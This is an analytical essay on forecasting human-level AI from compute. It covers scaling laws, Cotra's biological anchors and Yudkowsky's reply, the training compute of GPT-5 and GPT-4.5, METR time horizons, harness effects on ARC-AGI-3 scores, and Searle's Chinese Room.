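Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against the amount of text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the six covers a forward and a backward pass. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes about four more operations per parameter.

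Hoffmann and colleagues found that as training compute C increases, the loss is lowest if the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. They trained Chinchilla at this ratio, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A machine running at Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, would need almost two years to do this.

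The formula also gives the compute needed to reduce the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses a value of about 0.35 for α and notes that β is close to it. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited size then takes 2<sup>1/0.35</sup>, or about 7, times as many parameters, and halving the part that comes from limited text takes about 7 times as many tokens. Doing both takes roughly 50 times as much compute, and each further halving multiplies the compute by roughly 50 again. More hardware can therefore improve prediction without a new idea, but only if the hardware grows exponentially.

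Before 2022, developers followed earlier advice and trained very large models on little text for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, at only one or two tokens per parameter. The newer rule let developers get more from the same computers, so even the method for allocating compute was software that somebody had to improve. Later developers deliberately departed from the rule. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained a Llama 3 model of Chinchilla's size on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule advises. This extra training wastes some compute but produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

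### Why lower error is not the same as ability

The loss in the formula measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 1 percent to almost 100 percent. The loss on each answer falls by 4.6, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0046. A model could therefore learn arithmetic while the curve hardly moved, and we could not tell from the formula that it had.

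*Agentic Large Language Models* lists two other complications. Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, are nearly absent in small models and appear in larger ones. In other cases, known as inverse scaling, larger models do worse. The formula predicts neither effect, and it doesn't establish at what value of L a model could do the full range of human intellectual work, or whether any value would be enough. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI needs another way to estimate how much computation it takes.

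### Training and a human lifetime

One way to estimate the computation learning requires is to compare a model's training with a person's development. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses Carlsmith's central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain and assumes that people reach their peak productivity at about 32. That is roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by that age.

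Developers passed that figure in 2022 at the latest. Some values in the table follow from the rule C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI has not published figures for its later models, so those values are outside estimates. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that earlier GPT models each took about 100 times as much computation as the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue the pattern. This implies about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a newsletter article, puts the computation for GPT-4.5 at ten times that for GPT-4.

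| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, a program that plays *StarCraft II* (2019) | 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.6 |
| PaLM, from Google (2022) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 |
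| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 10<sup>26</sup> | 100 |

GPT-4 could write essays and programs, but it could not do everything an educated adult can do at a desk. So by Cotra's figures, ten lifetimes of computation were not enough to produce human-level software with the methods of 2023. Carlsmith's full range for the brain puts a lifetime between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the top of that range, the computation used to train GPT-4.5 had only just reached one lifetime.

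Assuming that a human lifetime was the right comparison, Cotra's median estimate was that training would take about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs in that lifetime, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. She pointed out that artificial networks need far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a feeling for faces or for how objects move, which a developer would have to supply or make up for with more training.

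By the same measure, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 5,000 lifetimes of reading. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that, so people evidently have a learning method that gets much more out of each word. That undiscovered method is a modern version of McCarthy's missing idea, but developers partly got around the lack of it by using more text and computation.

### Cotra's biological anchors

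The lifetime comparison was only a small part of Cotra's forecast. She worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Carlsmith's estimate. Her forecast asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. This is a different standard from human-level AI, though most writers treat the two as close.

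She considered six biological comparisons, or anchors, for how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. The table gives the median and weight for each, from Epoch AI's summary of her report:

| Anchor | Basis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
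| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She kept the last 10 percent for the possibility that all of these are too low.

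The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it learns to run a business. Training compute is the model's operations per second of experience, times the seconds in each horizon, times the number of horizons. In the genome anchor, a model runs at 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and has 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters. If each parameter needs about one horizon of five years, or 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, training takes about 10<sup>33</sup> operations. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

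The genome anchor resembles Kurzweil's argument that the brain must have a short design. She doubted the anchor because, to use so few parameters, researchers would have to understand how the genome builds a brain or invent something just as efficient, and they had done neither. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's argument.

For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a tiny worm, or roughly 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, and that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, they would have performed 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

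She then estimated when someone could afford these amounts of computing. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Her combined estimate was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

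### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought that no calculation of this kind could work. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue in which he also writes the lines of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which anyone can plot on a graph
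- how much researchers know about building minds, which nobody can measure well
- how much computing power it takes at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

The forecast is unreliable if either of the last two is unknown. Moravec had estimated only the first, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra's refinements had not fixed the problem. He compared these forecasters to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

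His main analogy compares computation to energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything, and he thought they would use computation just as differently.

The analogy goes a little too far, because a computer can use more or less electricity without changing the result of a calculation, whereas the number of operations limits which calculations it can do. Moravec's question about the mouse shows that such limits matter. But Yudkowsky is right that we can't infer from the brain's figure how much computation a different method would need, and averaging several biological figures doesn't remove that difficulty.

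He also challenged the idea that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they did, someone using only pre-2017 methods could match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute, and someone using 2006 methods could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He thought both implausible, because a new method can sometimes do what the old one could not have done with any practical amount of compute.

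Yudkowsky used these doubts to argue for an earlier date. Knowledge generally accumulates, so AI should require less and less computing power, and an estimate of that requirement based on today's methods will probably be too high. Someone who holds the software objection could accept all three of his factors and still expect AI to take centuries, since nobody knows how much knowledge is missing. Yudkowsky himself was confident and wrong in 1999, when he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

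Cotra's calculation can still serve as what Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound", a more modest use that avoids much of this criticism. If a developer could produce the software by training one enormous model with known methods, a better method would only bring the date forward. This still assumes that known methods would work with enough compute, which critics of scaling deny.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

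*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. She was close on computing prices and on companies' willingness to spend. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which she expected to make compute about 30 percent more useful each year, while the essay puts the figure at 200 percent. Mainly for this reason, effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

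The essay puts the gap at about twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 12. The choice of biological anchor matters much less, since removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. When John Crox used newer growth rates in that version, the forecast was 2030.

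Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can't directly tune their methods for a transformative task when no model can yet perform it. That worry is sensible, and close to the distinction between doing old tasks with less compute and doing new tasks at all, but the adjustment made her forecast worse.

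Software was therefore the hardest part to predict, as the critics had said, but it improved faster than Cotra expected. The critics had usually warned that forecasters would overestimate software progress. The correction is uncertain, because published rates of algorithmic progress differ widely and may depend on the growth of hardware.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. The essay finds that no change of method by early 2026 was large enough to fit his argument, since the reasoning models of 2024 still came from ordinary neural networks. It credits him with expecting AI before the 2050s. But he had allowed for either quick success with existing methods or the discovery of better ones, so faster progress doesn't confirm his claim that such dates are unknowable. If correcting two growth rates is enough to produce a plausible date, the calculation had some value. But in 2020 nobody could be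 sure which numbers needed correcting, and nobody can yet check the new date.

### What people had to supply

As of 2026, people know how to make a computer produce useful software from computation. Critics would do better to argue that each step depended on something computation did not provide.

Researchers at Google had to design the Transformer. Hoffmann and colleagues had to work out how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. Above all, millions of people had to write that text. A model that learns to explain physics from textbooks is drawing on centuries of human thought, and the same chips would have produced nothing comparable without that writing. On this view, the computer derived the software from human work instead of creating it.

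If developers run out of new text, D in the scaling formula stops growing. A larger model still reduces A/N<sup>α</sup>, but B/D<sup>β</sup> stays constant, so adding parameters eventually achieves almost nothing. Developers can repeat the text, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* notes that repetition brings diminishing returns. More computing power would then help little until someone found another source of data or a method that needs less.

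Reinforcement learning lets a computer produce its own training examples, as the Go programs did when they played against themselves. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, but they have no comparable test for a business plan or a historical argument. People also have to design the problems and the checks, which takes time.

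Two well-known researchers think present methods lack something more basic. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting text does not give a system the understanding of the physical world that people use when they plan. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have received as text. This undermines the comparison of reading lifetimes, in which children appear to need very little data. LeCun proposes a network that learns from video and predicts the important features of what will happen next. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules for reasoning.

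LeCun and Marcus disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants a different learning method, which would probably also need a great deal of computation, so his proposal fits Sutton's essay. Marcus wants to put back some of the structure that Sutton advised researchers to leave out.

Many of their colleagues share the doubt. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's presidential panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) included a survey of 475 people. TechSpot reports that 76 percent thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticized the vast investments in scaling because they came without a comparable effort to understand the systems.

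The survey is good evidence that researchers had not settled on scaling as the answer, but its respondents are not a random sample of the people who build the largest models. According to The Decoder, 67 percent of respondents worked in academia, where few researchers have access to the computers needed for such models, and the panel finished its work in spring 2025, before GPT-5 was released. The survey also provides little evidence about when the software might be developed, so it supports the claim that hardware is not sufficient, but not the claim that the software is very far off.

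### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a useful test because it broke the pattern of ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had found a better use for compute. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had usually taken about 100 times as much computation as post-training, which comes afterward. Around September 2024, researchers developed the reinforcement-learning techniques behind reasoning models. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same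 $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

The example of GPT-4.5 supports the software objection against the view that more computation always gives better results. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, but a better method using less compute overtook it within six months. Transformer quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

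*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much ten times the compute should improve a model, and found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least that much. GPT-4.5 is therefore not evidence that scaling had stopped working. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains for less money.

The new method also used growing amounts of computation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and further growth would then raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the release alone doesn't show whether that forecast was right, because a model's abilities don't reveal how much compute was used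 to train it.

Figures for training compute also cover only the final run. Developers first run many experiments to find out what works, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when these are included. It bases this on projections that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's review of 2025 also noted media reports suggesting that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. GPT-5's final run may therefore have been smaller partly because OpenAI did more experiments to find better methods.

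### Does computing power cause the software or permit it?

Moravec's followers can read this history as showing that computing power causes the software, meaning that once machines are cheap enough, some researcher will find a working method within a few years. Their critics can read the same history as showing that computing power only permits the software, and that the method might just as easily have come decades later. A forecaster can project a date from hardware only if the followers are right.

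Developers can isolate the effect of compute by changing it while keeping the method fixed. The Llama 3 family comes close to this. Meta released eight text models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, over eight months, which was too short a time for its methods to change much. The models that took more compute did better. Given a working method, computing power produces part of the software, namely the parameters.

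Running old methods on new machines would show how much the discoveries mattered. Yudkowsky's two challenges are tests of this kind, and Gundlach and colleagues ran a small version when they compared LSTMs with Transformers. If a large enough LSTM could match today's models, the Transformer would seem to have saved the field some years by reducing the computing power needed. If the LSTM stopped improving at a lower level, no amount of hardware would have replaced the discovery.

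The timing of discoveries is harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. This fits Moravec's view, since the ideas existed before the hardware they needed. But a list of successful ideas leaves out the ones nobody has had yet. It would be more informative to know how long each important method took to appear after computers that could run it became affordable. Short, regular delays would favor the view that hardware causes the software, while long, erratic ones would favor the view that it only permits it. Reasoning models arrived about seven years after the Transformer, but nobody has established how much earlier they could have worked on the hardware then available.

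A large AI company could test the question more directly by randomly dividing its researchers into groups of similar size and experience, giving some groups ten times as much computing power for experiments, and comparing how many useful methods each group found after two years. If the groups with more computing power found many more, hardware would be limiting the pace of discovery. If they found about the same number, the limit would be ideas, and Hanson's plan to give supercomputers to a few researchers would gain very little. No company has published such an experiment.

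## Do machine achievements answer the charge that this is not real intelligence?

Advocates also answer the software objection by pointing to what machines already do. If a program does work that takes intelligence in a person, somebody must have found at least part of the missing software, however much computing power or luck it took. Critics often reply that the program is not really intelligent. Some mean that it can't do most of what an intelligent person can, while others mean that it understands nothing, however well it performs. Tests can settle a good deal about ability, but they may never show whether a program understands anything.

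### From one task to intelligence

People often judge intelligence from a single task. An employer who hears that an applicant is a chess master may expect her to learn the job quickly, because people who are good at one demanding mental task tend to be good at others. Machines don't follow this pattern. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not have played checkers. Researchers call such a system narrow AI because it performs one kind of task and can't transfer the skill to others.

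In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate from about 2014, George Dvorsky, who writes about the future, thought that large numbers of expert programs could transform or endanger the world even if none of them could reason generally. Ramez Naam replied that most AI work had nothing to do with building minds that can reason generally, so he expected such minds to take much longer than enthusiasts believed. Dvorsky may be right about the danger, but narrow skill is probably not enough for Good's intelligence explosion. That requires machines that can design better machines, and research keeps raising problems that nobody prepared the machine for.

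### The AI effect

In his 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil complained that once AI reaches a goal, "it is no longer considered AI and becomes just a useful technique", which makes AI "inherently the set of problems we have not yet solved". He thought skeptics could keep dismissing progress by naming something computers still couldn't do as well as people, until computers matched people in every respect.

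Critics can reply that they were right to revise the test. Chess looked like a good test of intelligence when nobody could see how to play it well without thinking. Suppose that a machine with general intelligence would have a 90 percent chance of beating the champion, and that people think a narrow program would have a 1 percent chance. A win then multiplies the odds that the machine is generally intelligent by 90. Once somebody shows that fast search also gives a narrow program a 90 percent chance, a win leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no longer evidence of general intelligence.

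This defense works only when the critic can show that the machine's method is narrow, meaning that it doesn't also work on other tasks. A critic who drops a test merely because a machine has passed it has made the claim impossible to refute, and Kurzweil's complaint is then fair. Explaining how the machine passed isn't enough either. Neuroscientists may one day explain how people play chess, and that wouldn't show that chess players are unintelligent.

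### Watson

Kurzweil and his critics argued about this in the case of Watson, the IBM computer that won at *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Contestants on the show hear a clue in roundabout English, on almost any subject, and compete to name what it describes. According to Scientific American, David Ferrucci and a team of 25 researchers built Watson to do this against human champions. It had no connection to the Internet and relied on about 200 million pages of stored text. For each clue it went through four steps:

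1. It analyzed the grammar to work out what kind of thing the clue described.
2. It searched its documents for possible answers, often hundreds of them.
3. Many separate scoring programs rated the evidence for each answer, for example by checking whether the dates fitted.
4. It combined the ratings into a single level of confidence, using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions, and pressed the buzzer if the confidence was high enough.

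Watson finished with $77,147, compared with $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. But Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" that described Chicago by its two airports.

In an article published that October, Allen and Greaves blamed the brittleness of AI programs, which worked only within a narrow field, on assumptions that the designers had built in. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) denied that Watson was so narrow. He said it dealt with a vast range of human knowledge, coped with puns and metaphors, and outscored the two best players combined. It had also acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents, without programmers entering the facts one at a time. To people who said that Watson only used statistics, he replied that one could describe the chemical concentrations in a human brain as statistical information too.

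Allen and Greaves made the stronger argument about Watson. Kurzweil was right that it covered many subjects, but it did only one kind of task. It could name an opera or a chemical element from a clue, but it couldn't explain the opera's plot or plan an experiment. IBM then tried to use the technology in medicine, which was a fair test of whether the skill would transfer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson system for cancer treatment and never used it on patients. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

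Their description doesn't fit the models of 2026 nearly as well. The same language model can translate a letter, write a program and explain an opera's plot. A critic who says these models lack ability therefore has to point to harder tasks.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's measure of task length, called the time horizon, is the best-known attempt to put general progress on one scale. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to a model's results on software tasks that people have also done. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is roughly

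p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

The number h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The number β (beta) sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that the early version of Anthropic's Mythos has a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and about 3 hours at 80 percent. A β of 0.85 fits both figures. On the same curve, the model would reach 95 percent success only on tasks of about 30 minutes, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 4 minutes. A fitted curve is unreliable that far out, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. The discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the practical point that a 50 percent success rate is very useful when a person checks the output and discards the failures, but disastrous when the output goes straight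 to a customer.

The horizon has doubled about every four months in recent years. Two reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 suggest that this trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

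In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) questioned whether equal steps on the scale are equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The chart probably exaggerates progress in the years when the leading models were crossing that range, and the later gains were harder to achieve.

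The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could take over. A model could have a horizon of a month on such tasks and still be unable to run a shop.

### One model, two scores

Models have also been trained on enormous amounts of human programming work. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, is meant to test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games first. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model that finishes a game can still score badly if it wastes moves.

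ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, both published on the same day in September. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, and the difference came from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which sets the tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how much of the earlier conversation it sees.

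Two months earlier, OpenAI had found out how much this matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled with games that OpenAI's researchers thought it should manage. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person who forgot every plan after each move would do badly too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output.

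| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's standard | Withheld | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard | Withheld | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's settings | Withheld | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. The model scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's settings and reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness at maximum effort.

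News reports often compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but that difference reflects both a new model and a new harness. TNW notes that the fair comparison is on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. That is still a very large improvement in the model itself. OpenAI estimates that an average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so even Astra's 62.7 percent may be better than a typical person's score, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

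The gap is a problem for both sides of the software debate. The better harness needed no faster chips and no further training. On the games that Astra solved both ways, ARC Prize found that it was about 3.7 times as fast and used half as much text with OpenAI's settings. So a software change produced an ability that more reasoning on the same model had not, as Lanier would have expected. But the change was small. It consisted of two settings that OpenAI already used in its products, and devising them required no theory of the mind. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure came from a program that kept erasing the model's notes, though in July a skeptic could have cited its score as proof that such models can't learn in new situations.

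A harness can also do some of the work. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent officially, solved every level with a harness that let it search logs and run code. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. This is a company's claim about its own product, and the number of games matches the public set, so the result may not be directly comparable with the official score. The human players also had no code interpreter. The model and its tools produced the result together, but people also rely on tools for most skilled work.

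### Is Astra general intelligence?

According to TNW, OpenAI treated the 99.9 percent as the start of the age of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was lacking. By the foundation's definition, AGI must be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

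ARC Prize had announced at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so this does not seem to be another case of the AI effect. Its researchers had wrongly expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the machines could finish. On OpenAI's settings, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation instead, which is a reasonable next step because it had described the limits of its games before a machine beat them.

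Other tests show a smaller advance. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, at first gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. The company has since made its index harder. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Astra two points behind the new leader. A system with a new level of general ability should probably have moved further ahead on a broad set of tests.

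### Work without an answer key

Most of these benchmarks use tasks with definite right answers, which suits reinforcement learning, so high scores may not carry over to work that is harder to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, updated METR's measurements to try to find out whether they do. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage, the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

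In one task, models had to design a new test of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR placed the test designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving on work that has no automatic check, though more slowly than on the programming tasks.

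AI also does worse at paid work than on most benchmarks. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects in April. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared METR's chart with records from inside two AI companies. He calculated that models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the benchmark trend were 41 and 33 times as long.

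Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four, which probably reflects how messy real work is. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He also found that the length of real tasks had grown much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

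Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's 11-week investigation of the company's research. METR found that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, though mainly to AI that assisted human researchers, who were still in control.

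Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all the work, and nothing else limited progress, the company should have sped up much more than twofold. A twelvefold gain on 55 percent of the work and none on the rest would roughly double the pace. The estimates may also be too high, since they came from informal polls and interviews. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgment.

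The latest models are also unreliable in ways that a capable person usually is not. Tom's Hardware describes a test of factual knowledge, scored from −100 to +100, that deducts points for false answers but not for admitting ignorance. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, got 54. A system that answered 70 percent of the questions correctly, 16 percent wrongly and declined the rest would get the same score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote in late November that a newer version of Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted.

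By late 2026, it is no longer plausible that machines have only narrow abilities. The remaining complaint about their ability is that they are weak where goals are unclear and where nobody can check the answer quickly. That is a serious limitation for a machine meant to do original research, but it is much smaller than the one Allen and Greaves described. Machines could also show that they have overcome it by passing tests, as they have with earlier limitations.

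### Ability and understanding

No test result would satisfy the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules for producing other characters and passes those out. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer only follows rules as the man does, and the man understands no Chinese.

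Kurzweil answered in his 2005 book that the man is only one part of the system. Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does, and he argued that the understanding of Chinese would likewise belong to the man and the rules as a whole. He also thought the picture of a man with a book was misleading, because rules that could hold a convincing conversation would have to be as complex as a brain. Searle's reply to this kind of answer was that the man could memorize the whole book and still not know what any character meant. Kurzweil has shown that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance alone, but not that such a system does understand. Philosophers still disagree about whether it does.

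Searle's argument has no bearing on what computers can do. He assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so better performance can't refute him, and he gives no reason to expect worse performance. Someone can agree with him and still expect machines to outdo people at every kind of research. Conversely, in *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls Searle's position a philosophical dead end but does not share Kurzweil's optimism about technology.

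People often treat the two complaints as one. Shermer's standard response to Watson's victory, in Scientific American, was to ask whether Watson knew it had won. Part of that question concerns ability. Watson could not have discussed the match afterward, but a 2026 chatbot could discuss a game it had played. Shermer also asked whether Watson felt flushed with pride. Nothing Watson might say would settle that, because a program can produce the words of a proud winner whether or not it feels anything.

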